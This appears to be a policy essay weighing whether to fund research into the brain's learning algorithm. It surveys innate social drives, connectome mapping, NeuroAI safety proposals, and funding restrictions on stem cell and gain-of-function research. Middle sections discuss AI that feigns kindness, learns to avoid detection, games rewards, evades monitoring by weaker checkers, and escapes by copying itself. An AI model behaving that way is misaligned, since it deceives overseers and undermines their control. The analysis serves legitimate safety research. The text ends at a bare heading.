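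It isn't clear that the caregiver is trying to help. It may be relieving its own distress, since a drug that blocks stress responses reduced the grooming, and mice that could reach their injured cagemate had less stress hormone than those behind a divider. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* acknowledges that helping can have this motive. A commentary on another experiment with anesthetized mice, *Interpreting mouse’s intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, points out that the hormone oxytocin promotes approach and contact, which might be enough to trigger behavior that looks like help.

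### Mapping whole brains to find the drives

Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem has hundreds of small groups of neurons, so studying them one by one could take too long. If 300 groups matter and 15 laboratories each explain two of them every three years, the work would take 30 years, longer than the 5 to 25 years he estimates until superintelligent brain-like AI.

Connectomics could speed up the study of innate drives. In 2023 Byrnes argued that better wiring maps would help far more with these drives than with the cortex's learning algorithm. A map of the cortex mostly shows what one animal has learned, rather than how it learned it. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, the genome specifies much of the wiring, so a map would show the innate circuits themselves. Researchers have neglected most of these circuits except where a disease made them important, as obesity did for hunger. Byrnes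 added that people would still have to interpret the map and run experiments, and that human social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees.

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose that Congress give the National Science Foundation an extra $30 million a year for five years, or $150 million in total, of which about $50 million would pay for equipment. A new nonprofit would map the whole brains of a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are highly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in unusually cooperative colonies. Researchers could compare the maps to look for wiring associated with each kind of social behavior.

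The nonprofit would release a ten-cubic-millimeter sample in the first year and a complete male mouse brain, about 500 cubic millimeters, by the end of the second. In the third year it would label the reward circuits and publish a viewer that any AI laboratory could use. In the fourth year it would add the other species and hold a public event where AI safety researchers search the maps for steering circuits.

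Marblestone and Payne forecast that a map once projected to cost a billion dollars could soon cost nearer $30 million, using methods that label each neuron with its own molecular barcode and image thick pieces of tissue with light microscopes. Payne runs the organization that is developing such methods, and Marblestone co-founded its parent. A software engineer who worked on the fruit fly map told Byrnes in 2023 that mapping a whole mouse brain within roughly a decade was a somewhat optimistic goal, because people still had to correct the computer's tracing by hand. Even at twice the forecast cost, the project would need less money than the start-up Flourish has already raised.

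A whole-brain map also includes the cortex. Byrnes thinks this matters little, and the MICrONS map supports that view because it yielded no learning algorithm. The elephantnose fish is a counterexample, because its wiring did help researchers explain how a circuit learns. Mapping five brains might also reveal more about the cortex than mapping one. Wiring that all five share is less likely to result from one animal's learning, so it could help engineers work out the cortex's basic design.

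Marblestone and Payne don't try to limit that use. They promise a wiring template for energy-efficient chips and training for graduate students in brain-inspired AI. A cautious funder could ask for maps of only the hypothalamus and brainstem. Under Byrnes's theory, those maps would leave out the connections that matter most for kindness, because the cells that connect learned ideas to innate drives are mostly in the striatum and amygdala, which belong to the learning subsystem.

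### Better rewards could make better AI

Research on drives could also speed up the development of powerful AI. Byrnes himself says an AI needs some innate drives to become intelligent, and babies' attraction to faces and speech may be one reason they learn from so little data.

Byrnes replies that developers don't need neuroscience for this part. Machine-learning researchers have studied curiosity for years, and a program that recognizes human speech is trivial to build. He thinks a competent researcher might find an adequate set of drives after a couple of tries, although he admits it could be very hard.

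Marblestone supports the same research, but his view is less reassuring. He writes that AI researchers have substantially mastered network designs and learning rules, while the signals that determine what a network learns remain "deeply underexplored". He expects neuroscience's remaining surprises for AI to come from studying those signals. If he is right, the foundation would be moving the cortex team to the part of neuroscience most likely to improve AI. The unsuccessful BabyLM experiment with rewards modeled on child development is weak evidence against his view, because its rewards were much simpler than anything in a hypothalamus.

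A funder could reduce the risk by supporting research on drives that intelligence doesn't need. Work on compassion or guilt should help developers of powerful AI less than work on curiosity or on what captures an infant's attention. Work on compassion or guilt could still help them if it produced a general solution to the symbol grounding problem, which would let them connect any reward they liked to an AI's learned ideas.

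Jeff Hawkins, whose theory of the cortex underlies the Thousand Brains Project, sees less reason to study drives to make AI safe. In Byrnes's paraphrase, Hawkins argues that a copy of the cortex would have no goals and would be as harmless as a map on a table, because greed and self-preservation come from other parts of the brain. Byrnes answers that a cortex without motivation wouldn't do anything, so developers would have to add motivations, and the danger depends on which ones they choose.

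### How sharp the division is

Byrnes's division resembles the "triune brain", a theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which a reptilian brain, an emotional brain and a rational brain evolved one on top of another. Neuroscientists have rejected that theory, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three. Byrnes himself calls it "rubbish". Like Chen and Macosko, he divides the brain by what its parts compute, not by when they evolved, and all three point out that even fruit flies have a separate learning center. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett has argued that words such as "sadness" don't correspond one-to-one with innate reactions. Byrnes agrees, and claims only that some innate circuits help cause what people call sadness or altruism.

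The boundary between the steering and learning subsystems is still uncertain. Chen and Macosko put a region called the pallidum in the steering subsystem, while Byrnes puts most of the larger structure that contains it in the learning subsystem. Chen and Macosko also acknowledge that the steering subsystem changes during life, for example at puberty, as body fat rises or falls, and when an animal becomes dominant. They compare these changes to updating a few settings, whereas the cortex adjusts vast numbers of connections.

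The grooming experiment is harder to classify. Byrnes assigns the amygdala to the learning subsystem, yet activating the experiment's central neurons, which are in the amygdala, produced licking movements with no other mouse present. The amygdala might contain innate circuits for care, or its neurons might have learned when to trigger a reaction that the brainstem carries out. Experience affects this behavior either way, since *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* reports that receiving help can make an animal more likely to help others. The proposal can work without a sharp boundary between the subsystems, but a grant rule that permits work on "steering" regions and forbids work on "learning" regions would be hard to apply to a project like this one.

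### From a mouse circuit to a reward function

Even if neuroscientists explained compassion completely, developers might be unable to use the result, because the AI might not learn as a brain does. Marblestone says that if large language models are enough to reach general AI, Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety. In the theory, people recognize another person's pleasure using cells trained on their own pleasure. A language model has no hunger, pain or heartbeat to train such cells on, so developers would have to invent substitutes. A brain-like AI would be a better match, but it might not have a body either.

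Innate drives, including human ones, also fail in settings evolution never prepared them for. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length. The plants they eat respond to temperature, so as the climate warms, the herds arrive at the wrong time. Similarly, people's taste for energy-rich food now leads them to refined sugar. An AI that could copy itself or rewrite its own code would be further from the conditions in which compassion evolved than any person is. Marblestone warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to superintelligence.

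Developers wouldn't want to copy all of the human innate social drives. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* divides the output of his proposed circuit into four kinds of reward, including one for schadenfreude. An engineer could fix the friendliness term at +1 so that the AI never enjoyed anyone's pain. But no animal is known to work that way, so there would be no biological evidence that the altered version is stable.

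The circuits that neuroscientists have found so far are much simpler. The one that Liu and colleagues found could be written roughly as a program in which social need rises when the animal is alone and falls when something soft touches it, and the fall in need is the reward. An AI with that reward would seek soft contact, and a cloth-lined tunnel would partly satisfy it. The reward doesn't depend on whether anyone else is well. The grooming circuit does respond to another animal's pain, but if the reward comes from relief of the caregiver's own distress, an AI could earn it by staying away from anyone who suffers. Mice born without the vasopressin receptor similarly avoided distressed cagemates.

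The cell atlases show where most of the genetically specified detail is, and the circuit studies show that some of that detail controls social behavior. To write a reward function for kindness, an engineer would also need to know which learned ideas trigger the circuits in people, how strongly each drive is weighted relative to the others, and how the whole system behaves when a much more capable learner tries to maximize the reward. In five years the cortex team might identify a few more circuits. If somebody found the learning algorithm at the early end of Byrnes's range, developers would still have no tested reward function for compassion to use with it.

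## Comparing brain-like AI with other paths to general AI

A brain-like AI could be safer than what developers would build instead, even if it lacked compassion. If so, refusing the cortex team would be a mistake, because restraint affects both when general AI arrives and which kind arrives first. The main alternatives are scaled-up language models and whole-brain emulation.

The worked example of costs and benefits treated all these paths as equally safe. In the column closer to Byrnes's views, brain research had a 30% chance of finding the algorithm before another path reached superintelligence, and restraint delayed the discovery by a year. If language models have a 10% chance of reaching superintelligence during that extra year, restraint moves 3 percentage points of probability from the brain-like path to language models. If the brain-like path is also ten points more likely to end in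 catastrophe, this shift lowers the total risk by 0.3 points. At $100 trillion for a catastrophe avoided, that is worth $300 billion, ten times the benefit of the delay itself. The same shift loses $300 billion if the brain-like path is ten points safer, and a safety advantage of only two-thirds of a point would cancel the $20 billion net benefit in that column.

### What brains might teach AI developers about safety

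*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for learning about safety from brains. Its fifteen authors, who include Zador, Marblestone and Payne, start from the observation that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence and that they have useful safety properties.

Mineault and colleagues hope to identify the mechanisms behind several human abilities and build them into AI. One is robustness to small changes in what we see. A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier confidently label a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave. People also explore unfamiliar places fairly safely, partly because they are born expecting objects to persist and obey physical limits, and they cooperate, which depends on working out what others want and mean. Mineault and colleagues evaluate eight proposals, three of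 which would reveal little about how brains learn.

| Proposal | What researchers would do | Would it also reveal how brains learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Model the senses | Train networks to predict how sensory neurons respond, then study why the senses are so robust | Little, because the model describes a brain that has already learned |
| Imitate whole animals | Train a model on an animal's brain activity and behavior, and give it a virtual body | Possibly |
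| Simulate brains in physical detail | Combine wiring maps with the electrical and chemical properties of neurons | Yes, if the simulation is to learn |
| Build cognitive architectures | Model human reasoning in parts that engineers can check separately | Partly, since the models should capture what lets people learn from few examples |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Make an AI represent the world more as people do | Little, though the AI might need fewer examples |
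| Retrace evolution | Train AI through a series of challenges like those that animals faced | Possibly |
| Infer the brain's goals | Work out which rewards and errors the brain learns from | Partly, though mainly about rewards |
| Borrow neuroscience's methods | Use them to study the inside of AI models | Little |

The last column is a rough judgment. A foundation could accept much of this case but still refuse to fund the cortex team, and instead fund models of the senses and better ways to inspect AI. Mineault and colleagues prefer methods that improve safety without greatly increasing capability, but they also want a simulation of the whole mouse cortex within seven years, which is closer to what Byrnes fears.

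Researchers used artificial networks to test part of the argument that copying the brain would make AI more robust. As a stand-in for a brain, they trained a small network to resist deliberately misleading inputs. They then trained other networks to copy its answers, and some to copy its internal activity as well. With the smallest training set, networks that copied only the answers answered 45% of misleading inputs correctly, and those that also copied the activity answered 62% correctly. Networks trained on misleading inputs got 68%. Combining this training with copying the activity added at most one point, and a developer could match that gain by roughly doubling the computation.

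In a second test, with photographs, the benefit shrank and then disappeared as the researchers added noise to the neural activity, and real recordings of neurons are noisy. Mineault and colleagues conclude that there is only a narrow direct path from brain data to robust AI, though they hope that a better understanding of the brain will inspire new methods. Robust perception is also only a small part of safety, since an AI that recognizes objects reliably may still be willing to harm people.

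### Why a brain-like learner might deceive people

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, expects that without new safety methods, brain-like AGI would pursue its goals with complete indifference to people while pretending to be kind. He thinks today's language models are mostly not like this, and attributes the difference to how each kind of AI gets its abilities.

An LLM in pretraining learns to produce the text it reads, so it copies the behavior it observes in people. Most kindness in human writing is sincere, so the model's kindness usually doesn't turn into betrayal when the situation changes. Brains have no such mechanism; hearing a word doesn't make the listener say it. People imitate others when they want to, and Byrnes traces that desire to rewards. A teenager may take up skateboarding because an admired classmate does it, and avoid it if a despised one does.

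Byrnes illustrates the importance of imitation with invented numbers for an LLM writing a difficult proof. With random parameters, its chance of success is 10^−50. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, training on human or AI ratings raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10^47, or about 156 doublings, and the later training multiplies it by 300, or about 8 doublings. Measured in doublings, 95% of the improvement comes from imitation during pretraining, close to his rough figure of 99%.

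A brain-like AGI would get all its competence from rewards. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine having no innate social drives and watching a man called Ahmed wait in line for ice cream. The observer learns that waiting in line leads to ice cream, but will join the line only if they already want ice cream. Watching Ahmed be patient teaches the observer how the world works but doesn't make them want to be patient. An AI that learned this way could understand people very well and use that knowledge only to manipulate them.

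Its developers would try to prevent this by penalizing lies. But they can penalize only the lies they detect, so the AI could learn either "don't lie" or "don't get caught". Byrnes expects it to learn the second, because that would better serve its goals. It would then behave well until it could copy itself onto the internet or rewrite its own reward, when a penalty would come too late. Simpler mistakes in the reward would matter too. For example, one game-playing program learned to avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever.

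A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after its developers had tested it. After six months of planning a company, it would have new knowledge and options, and perhaps new motives. Some researchers hope to use weaker, trusted AIs to check a sample of a stronger AI's decisions. Byrnes objects that a checker would need to know what the stronger AI learned in those six months to judge even one decision, so checking a thousandth of the work would be almost as hard as redoing all of it. The checker might also come to share the stronger AI's motives as it acquired that knowledge.

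### Replies to Byrnes

Greenblatt replied in the comments that many current safety methods would transfer to a brain-like AI. He named training on human feedback, inspecting a model's internals, and control (limiting the harm an untrusted AI can do). He also expects developers to combine such an AI with an LLM, in which case it would start with some human habits.

Inspection seems the most likely of the three to transfer, since developers could read every connection in a brain-like AI as they can in an LLM. Training on feedback is more doubtful. Byrnes points out that in LLMs this training makes small changes to behavior that pretraining has already produced, and developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. A brain-like AGI has no such starting point, so the rewards have to produce all its behavior. When developers train an LLM too hard on a learned measure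 of human approval, it may exploit a flaw in the measure by printing one word over and over. Byrnes expects a more powerful reinforcement learner to exploit such flaws with competent plans instead. This is plausible but untested, because no such learner exists.

Other commenters proposed having an AI judge give the rewards, since it can recognize bad behavior that no programmer thought to list. One argued that judging is often easier than doing, and that spam filters work well even though spammers try to fool them. Byrnes replied that engineers improve spam filters by letting them fail and then fixing them, which doesn't work if the first failure is an escape. A judge also can't tell from an AI's record what it would do with an opportunity it has never had.

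One commenter found it odd that the brain's small steering subsystem guides a much larger cortex without constantly being fooled. Byrnes answered that neither part is an agent with its own goals. He added that if one did treat them as agents, the steering subsystem does get fooled, for example when a person takes Ozempic to suppress hunger.

Another reply favors language models more directly, because developers could add reinforcement learning and continual learning to them one piece at a time. Each version would have more of the abilities that make a superintelligence dangerous, and researchers could develop safety methods on it before building the next. The commenter who proposed this admitted that the last step would still be frightening, because earlier methods might fail when all the pieces were combined. But the brain-like path would offer similar practice only if Greenblatt is right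 that weak versions would come first.

The commenters also disagreed about whether an AI's good motives would carry over to its successors. Greenblatt thinks an AI that truly valued honesty, if asked to build a successor, would either try to make it honest too or admit that it wasn't going to. Another commenter compared some moral rules to disgust at picking up insects, which doesn't stop a person from hiring someone else to do it. An AI that refused to kill might likewise build a successor without that rule.

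Byrnes does not think the problem is hopeless. Evolution could influence what people want only through innate drives, whereas developers can write an AI's drives themselves. He guesses that the human reward function for compassion and for following norms would take dozens or hundreds of lines of code. Nobody knows what those lines are. Byrnes, like Mineault and colleagues, wants researchers to learn what the brain rewards, so they disagree less than they seem to. But Mineault and colleagues' account of human safety assumes social motives that, in Byrnes's view, a brain-like AGI would have only if somebody worked them out first.

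### What human behavior implies

Human cooperation shows that a powerful learner can care about others and keep learning for decades, but not that every such learner will. People cooperate partly because others can punish or abandon them. If cooperation served a person's selfish interests in 95% of situations, someone with no concern for others would still cooperate in all of those, and an observer could discover the lack of concern only in the other 5%. An AI that became much more powerful than people would face more situations in which cooperation didn't serve its selfish interests.

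People with ordinary brains carry out most wars and persecutions, which shows that innate social drives aren't enough to prevent abuses of power. Mineault and colleagues accept this, and add that even copying an exemplary person such as Gandhi would raise hard questions. They propose copying selected abilities instead, so that the AI would have the useful parts of human nature without the aggression. No human has ever had that combination, so there is little historical evidence about how such an AI would behave with great power.

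Copying also removes the protection against abuse of power that comes from people being different. Suppose one person in a hundred would abuse absolute power. A government of a hundred people chosen at random would have on average one such member, and the others could resist. A government of a hundred copies of one random person would have a 99% chance of having no such members and a 1% chance of being made up entirely of them. Human tyrants depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but a mind that can copy itself could fill those positions with copies.

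Speed also makes human experience less relevant. A mind running a thousand times faster than a person would live through thirty years in eleven days. People's values often change over thirty years, but their friends, children and colleagues see it happening. A fast mind's values could change just as much before its developers finished one round of tests.

### Language models as the alternative

Byrnes doesn't recommend LLMs as the safe alternative. To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose that after pretraining, 60% of a model's behavior is kind and stays kind, 6% is kind only until betrayal is advantageous, and the rest is rude or incoherent. Training on ratings removes the rude and incoherent behavior, but raters can't distinguish sincere kindness from temporary kindness, so the ratio between them stays at ten to one. Reinforcement learning on difficult tasks then rewards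 whatever works, including deceit, and the ratio gets worse. Byrnes thinks that if LLMs ever became AGI, it would be through much more reinforcement learning, along with continual learning, and they would lose much of what makes them safe today.

Early signs from this kind of training partly support Byrnes. When he wrote in 2025, heavy users were reporting that the newest reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier LLMs. Careless training was part of the cause. Byrnes says Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted to using faulty exercises that a model could pass by cheating, and he presumes that developers will fix them.

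One commenter thought this was already happening, because Anthropic's Claude 4 exploited such faults much less than Claude 3.7 had. But developers can see obvious cheating and train against it, which makes it easier to correct than the scheming Byrnes fears. They would see nothing to correct in a model that behaves well until betrayal benefits it. Still, researchers can already look for both kinds of behavior in LLMs, but not in brain-like AGI.

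Work on LLMs may also lead to brain-like AGI, since Byrnes expects that LLMs with general intelligence would invent it. One commenter thought this would be safer than people inventing it, because the AIs could all be as capable as the best human researchers and so coordinate better than people. Byrnes doesn't expect AIs to be wiser or more cooperative than people.

### Whole-brain emulation

With an emulation, nobody would need to write a reward function for compassion, because a faithful copy of a kind person would be kind for the same reasons the person is, even if nobody understood those reasons. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as summarized by Mineault and colleagues, gives three arguments for emulation. The first is that people have long experience in understanding one another, so they could understand an emulation. The second is that an emulation would inherit human values.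 The third is that it would need enormous investment in scanning equipment, so governments could see it coming, whereas a scientific insight might speed up other paths without warning.

Mineault and colleagues find weaknesses in all three. People may not understand a mind that thinks much faster than they do, human motives include aggression and the desire for power, and the first crude emulations could help build better ones quickly. Emulation could still be worth pursuing if the alternatives are worse. Participants in a workshop they cite rated emulation as potentially the most valuable contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, and the least feasible.

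Four of the fastest electron microscopes that Mineault and colleagues describe could together image a cubic millimeter of brain in five weeks. A human brain is about 1.3 million cubic millimeters, so scanning one in ten years would take some 50,000 microscopes. They extrapolate that the whole map would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion, mostly to pay people to correct the computer's tracing. They think molecular barcodes and light microscopes might bring this below $1 billion within ten years, if the methods work at that scale.

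A wiring map alone does not provide a working simulation of a brain. Detailed simulations of 30,000 to 50,000 neurons take about 500 hours on one processor core to reproduce one second of activity. At that rate, simulating one second of a human brain's 86 billion neurons would take roughly a billion core-hours. Researchers have run human-scale simulations that treat each neuron as a single point, but nobody knows whether such simple neurons are good enough. Wiring maps also leave out the rules by which synapses change, which Mineault and colleagues think are probably crucial to an accurate model.

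The cortex team is looking for those same rules, which is why some people who would welcome a finished emulation oppose the research. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that the work is harmful until it succeeds completely, because researchers would learn to emulate parts of a brain first, and AI companies could use those parts without waiting for a complete emulation with human values. As a rough illustration, if a project needs five separate breakthroughs, including the learning rules, and has an even chance of achieving each, it will achieve all five about 3% of the time. About 47% of the time, it will find the learning rules but miss at least one of the others, which is fifteen times as likely as full success.

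The critic also rejects the obvious ways around this. An emulation that left out learning and copied only the brain's fast electrical activity could not form lasting memories and would be about as useful as a present-day LLM. One that used machine learning to fill in whatever researchers failed to measure might pass for a person for thirty seconds but become steadily less human over days. A single secret project, meant to keep partial results from AI companies, would probably leak because of its size and length.

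Few detailed findings about brains have turned into AI algorithms, which gives some reason to doubt the argument. The critic agrees but replies that neuroscientists haven't yet learned enough for their findings to be worth borrowing. The argument also depends on nobody else having the learning algorithm. If a company such as Flourish had already found it but not yet built a dangerous AI, an emulation project would reveal little more, and racing to finish an emulation might make sense. Until someone finds the algorithm, anyone who wants emulation to come first has the same reason as Byrnes to hope that the cortex team fails.

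### The three paths side by side

| Path | Governability | Alignment prospects | State of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled language models | Fair for the largest training runs, but thresholds are eroding | Helped by imitation of people, which more reinforcement learning may undo | Observations of working models, none of them superintelligent |
| Brain-like AGI | Poor if a few chips are enough, better if early versions are inefficient | Poor without innate social drives, possibly good with them | Theory, and analogies with people and game-playing programs |
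| Whole-brain emulation | Good while scanning needs large facilities, poor once people can copy the file | Good for a faithful copy of a good person, unknown for a partial one | A simulated fly brain that reproduces some feeding and grooming |

Almost none of this comes from direct tests. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI or emulated any mammal's brain, and the reports of cheating compare LLMs that differ in many ways besides their amount of reinforcement learning. Researchers could test Byrnes's mechanism better by training two models to the same level of skill, one mostly by imitation and one mostly by rewards, and comparing how they behave when it seems nobody is watching. The evidence somewhat favors Byrnes's view that a brain-like AGI without social drives would be the more dangerous of the first two paths. But a difference of two-thirds of a percentage point in the other direction could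 reverse the decision about the cortex team, and no existing experiment can measure the difference even to within ten points.

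## Historical cases of steering science through public funding

The value of refusing the cortex team depends on how long the refusal would delay the discovery, and the one-year and three-month delays used so far were only illustrations. Governments have withheld public money from particular lines of research before, and this section covers four cases. Economists measured what happened to human embryonic stem cell research after one such restriction. The other three cases help explain why some restrictions last and others don't, but this section has no comparable measurements for them.

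### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can become any of the body's more than 200 cell types, so doctors hope to use them to replace damaged tissue. To get them, researchers take apart a human embryo that is a few days old, usually one created during fertility treatment. Many people who oppose abortion object to this for the same reasons.

Congress restricted funding for embryo research before anyone had isolated human embryonic stem cells. Since 1996 the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which Congress renews every year, has barred federal money for creating human embryos for research and for research that destroys them. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin therefore used money from the biotechnology company Geron when he isolated the cells in 1998. The Clinton administration's lawyers then concluded that the cells are not embryos, so the government could pay for work on cells that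 someone else had extracted.

President George W. Bush kept that distinction but added a cutoff date. Federal money could support research only on cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) that already existed on August 9, 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* reports 21 eligible lines. The policy did not restrict private or state money, but a laboratory that also had federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work separate, which often meant building a duplicate laboratory.

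President Barack Obama lifted the limit on March 9, 2009. Opponents sued, and the case lasted until January 2013, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. The Dickey-Wicker amendment is still in force. In January 2026 NIH stopped reviewing new cell lines while it looks for ways to rely less on embryonic cells, though scientists can still use the 503 lines it has approved (AABB, *NIH Pauses New hESC Registry Submissions, Seeks Input on Alternative Biotechnologies*, 2026). FASEB, a federation of scientific societies, has asked NIH to end the pause (Randolph, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*, 2026).

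### How much stem cell research the limit stopped

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates what American researchers would have done without the 2001 policy. It counts how many American and foreign papers cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells each year, and does the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists had made breakthroughs in both subjects in 1998, and the two seemed about equally important in 2001, but only stem cell research faced funding limits. If American work fell behind foreign work on stem cells but not on RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

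American stem cell research was 51% below its expected level in 2001, about 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below from 2004 to 2007, though the gap in 2007 alone was too small to distinguish from zero. The first drop came too early to be explained by President Bush's August 2001 announcement, because an experiment takes six months to a year to appear in print. Furman and colleagues point to the uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put stem cell grant applications on hold. A funder may slow a field just by announcing that it is reconsidering its grants.

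Adding up these shortfalls gives a rough estimate of the delay. The total is 0.51 + 2 × 0.59 + 4 × 0.29, or about 2.9 years of normal American output over seven years. American scientists write about a third of the field's papers, so the world would have lost about one year of work over the seven years.

That is probably too high, because the method compares Americans with foreigners and can't distinguish research that stopped from research that moved abroad. Suppose that without the policy, American and foreign scientists would each have written 160 papers in total, and that with it, 40 of the American papers were written abroad instead. The American total would be 120, which is 40% below the foreign total of 200, but the world would still have 320 papers.

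In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) found less damage. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of them, the same share as for RNA interference. They also found a lag in the early 2000s, so the two studies disagree less than their main findings suggest. Over a decade, the field made up most of its losses. The policy did reduce the creation of new cell lines, its real target, but only by about 6% relative to other American work on the cells.

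Countries that restricted the research itself, by law or through strong social norms, fell much further behind. Germany, Japan, France, Italy and six other countries produced 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but 28% of those on other stem cells. Scientists' reluctance could explain part of this difference, but it still suggests that a funding limit is much weaker than a legal one when other funders are willing to pay.

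### Who paid instead

Rich universities adapted first. Average output fell by about 33% at the top 25 American research universities, which recovered almost completely, and by about 46% at other institutions. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Other American researchers worked with foreign colleagues, and papers by these mixed teams fell behind only in 2001.

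State governments paid later but spent more. The Burrill Report counts nearly 750 grants worth about $1.3 billion from six states between December 2005 and the end of 2009. From 2007 on, these states spent more each year on human embryonic stem cell research than the federal government, according to Georgia Tech's *States Now Fund Majority of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. Much of this work would have been eligible for federal grants anyway. So the limit on federal funding probably attracted more money to the field than it kept out, because it turned an obscure branch of cell biology into a cause that donors and voters wanted to support.

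The same could happen with brain research. If a foundation announced that it had refused the cortex team because the project might produce an extremely efficient AI, some investors would see that as a reason to invest. A quiet refusal would avoid this but would not change what other funders think.

A different technology eventually made the stem cell dispute less important. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse skin cells into something very like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 two groups did the same with human cells. Bush had ordered federal support for such alternatives in June 2007. The American limit doesn't deserve credit for the discovery, since Yamanaka worked in Japan and had built on studies of mouse embryos. But the new cells gave scientists who wanted versatile cells a reason to use something other than embryonic ones, which the limit couldn't do. Byrnes's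 proposal to study innate drives doesn't offer a similar substitute, because a company that wants an efficient learning algorithm can't use a circuit for compassion instead.

### Gain-of-function research on viruses

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or other microbe a new ability, such as spreading through the air between mammals. Virologists do them to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic, but critics fear that an altered virus could escape. The critics gained support after a dispute over whether to publish two papers on H5N1 bird flu, and again in 2014, when US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox.

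In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals through the air. It also asked researchers to voluntarily pause such work already under way. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later let at least ten continue. Several of the exceptions concerned MERS, which doesn't infect ordinary mice. To test vaccines in mice, scientists had to adapt either the mice or the virus, and adapting the virus gives it the new ability to infect mice.

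A harder case arose in 2016, when NIH staff asked EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whether its plan to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses fell under the pause. NIH decided that it didn't, partly because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people. But it required the researchers to stop and report back if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as much as its parent. In a later experiment, mice infected with a hybrid became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH said EcoHealth had broken the rule by failing to report this promptly, and EcoHealth disagreed, even though the rule set a numerical limit.

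The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services began to review proposals one at a time. The new rules covered experiments expected to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". The review panel saw only a handful of projects in its first years, and it approved two bird flu projects that had been waiting since 2014. These experiments require expensive high-security laboratories, which probably explains why donors did not step in as they had for stem cells. A funding pause may therefore delay cortex research longest if the research depends on animal laboratories and electron microscopes, and hardly at all if it depends on small models.

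### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

In 2024, the US government wrote a stricter review policy that was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to replace it within 120 days and to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). In the order, he accused the Biden administration of insufficient oversight (White House, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, 2025). On June 18, NIH told institutions to check all their projects by June 30 (Elliott, 2025).

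NIH and other agencies had only the order's broad definition to apply. According to 虎嗅网's Chinese report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), they suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others studied antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen. If the tuberculosis projects were all harmless, at least half the suspensions were false alarms. That would put the real rule between the invented narrow and broad filters in the discussion of medical research, which had false-alarm rates of 40% and 78%.

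The permanent version came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, 2026, abandons lists of named pathogens. It covers any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing, and bars funding for research that meets two conditions:

- It seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to a useful drug.
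- It could have "significant negative societal consequences", which may include the spread of dangerous information.

Research counts as "potential" dangerous research if experts would expect one of the seven outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood". It may go ahead if a single national review body recommends it. Every applicant for federal life science funding has to state in writing which category applies. A scientist who gets the category wrong can lose federal funding for up to five years.

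The drug-resistance outcome shows the difficulty. A standard way to learn how an antibiotic works is to grow bacteria that resist it, but the same experiment makes a pathogen resistant. Whether the policy prohibits the experiment depends on its consequences for society, which microbiologists have no standard way to estimate. According to a footnote, the benefits for medicine should count too, but it doesn't specify how much. The policy also gives agencies two different deadlines for publishing guidance on how to apply it, 120 days in one passage and 180 in another.

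Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter rules, said the policy could be both too lax and too strict. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology expects the policy to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. These critics have little else in common, so their agreement that the wording is too broad or uncertain deserves some weight.

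Two gaps in the policy matter for brain research. It doesn't cover privately funded work, although universities with federal grants have to report such work each year, and officials say they will consider further rules. It also exempts purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. That exemption is tolerable in biology because a virus designed on a computer does no harm until somebody makes it, but a learning algorithm can be dangerous while it is still on a computer. A similar rule for brain research would therefore exempt the work that Byrnes fears most.

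### Mirror life

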